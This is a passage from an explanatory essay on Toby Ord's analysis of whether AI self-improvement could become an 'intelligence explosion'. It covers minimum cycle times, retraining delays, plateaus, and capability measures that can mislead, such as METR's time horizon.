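Taken literally, this means the twenty-sixth doubling takes less than two seconds, which is too little time to design a chip, let alone make one. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used more detailed equations that reached infinity after roughly 5, 11 or 21 years, depending on spending. He recognised that such an infinity usually means the equations have stopped being valid, but he still expected at least hundredfold growth in the 11-year case.

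If no cycle can take less than 3 months, growth speeds up at first, then settles into an ordinary exponential of four doublings a year.

| Doublings | Total gain | Time if cycles keep halving | Time with a floor of 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16-fold | 45 months | 45 months |
| 10 | About a thousandfold | Just under 48 months | 63 months |
| 20 | About a millionfold | Just under 48 months | 93 months |
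| 40 | About a trillionfold | Just under 48 months | 153 months |

If software efficiency followed this pattern, Forethought's trillionfold gain would take almost thirteen years instead of four.

Even with a floor, the pace of growth depends on how much each cycle improves capability. If each cycle added a fixed amount instead of doubling capability, growth would be linear. If successive three-month cycles multiplied capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, it would rise more than 32,000-fold in a year, and the next year's rise would be far larger. Capability would still be finite on every date, but it would be growing too fast for that to be reassuring.

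### How short a cycle could get

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that improvement cycles can get arbitrarily short. Replacing the technology that prints the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving a model's main training takes months. An agent can rewrite its harness in seconds, but Ord expects such a narrow loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same.

Training time has no fixed minimum, because developers can shorten it with better algorithms. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that, if retraining took no time, software would have to double in efficiency about five times before research went twice as fast. With retraining included, it would take six doublings, because developers would use one of them to halve the training time instead of making a better model. On this estimate,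 acceleration takes only about 20 per cent longer.

The delay would be longer if AI took over the research suddenly. In a simple simulation where training runs still lasted 100 days when this happened, retraining increased the time to infinity from about 5 months to 16. Both calculations assume that training can keep getting shorter, but Ord expects it to reach a minimum. So far, training runs have been getting longer, as Epoch AI's figures showed. But developers chose longer runs to get better models, and they could choose shorter ones if speed became more valuable.

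### From speed-up to plateau

Ord thinks a sequence with both a minimum generation time and a maximum capability is plausible. At first, people do all the research and capability grows exponentially. As AI systems take over, each generation takes less time and the growth rate rises. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches its maximum.

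Growth is faster than exponential only in the second phase, but the third could be just as dangerous. If AI research went ten times as fast as people could manage alone, each year would bring a decade of progress, even with no further acceleration.

It would be hard to tell during the second phase how the process would end. Growth of 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after is faster than exponential, but it would never reach infinity if that pattern continued. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what comes next. Liu and colleagues similarly caution that gains over a few generations don't show that acceleration will last. A doubled pace at one company is therefore evidence of a speed-up, but we can infer little from it about how high the plateau would be.

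### When the measure misleads

A measure of capability can also go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works between errors. Suppose it does one task a minute:

| Accuracy | Average time between errors |
|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 100 minutes |
| 99.9 per cent | 1,000 minutes |
| 99.99 per cent | 10,000 minutes |
| 100 per cent | Infinite |

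For the same system, a graph of the time between errors would rise without limit, while a graph of accuracy would rise to 100 per cent and stop. If the tasks were simple sums, even a pocket calculator would have an almost infinite time between errors.

Ord applies this warning to METR's time horizon, a widely used measure based on how long people take to do the tasks an AI system can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer tasks in METR's test, but it might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

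Someone looking only at accuracy might also think that progress had almost stopped when it had not. A rise from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one point to a system's score, but it cuts the number of errors to a tenth.

Switching between a measure and its logarithm matters less here than in the dispute over chess ratings. It can change whether growth looks faster than exponential, but if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. A measure that leaves out important abilities is a more serious problem. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would let today's kinds of models excel at work whose quality no program can score. Forethought's trillionfold figure has the same weakness, because it measures effective compute rather than the range of things a system can do.

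### Stalling near human level or far above it

If the process stalled slightly above human level, the everyday claim, as people usually word it, would be true, because AI systems would have improved themselves until they reached a limit. But Good's conclusion that machines would leave human intelligence far behind would be false.

If AI stopped improving at the level of a good researcher, it could still change the world enormously, because developers could run huge numbers of copies. The stall might also be temporary. Science kept advancing while average test scores levelled off in several countries, and a large community of AI researchers might also find a new kind of algorithm or chip that raised the limit. A few years without progress would therefore be weak evidence that the limit was permanent.

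The physical limits don't suggest a ceiling near human level, and programs already play chess and Go far better than people. If progress stalled early, the cause would more likely be data, the type of algorithm or flaws in the starting system. The seventh premise therefore holds only if AI systems, or the people working with them, overcome one such obstacle after another.

If they did, and the process stalled only far above human level, Good would be right about where it led, even if it took decades. The generation time would determine how much people could do along the way. If each cycle took at least three months, a trillionfold gain would take forty doublings, giving developers forty systems to examine over almost thirteen years. If the cycles kept halving in length, the last thirty systems would arrive within two days.
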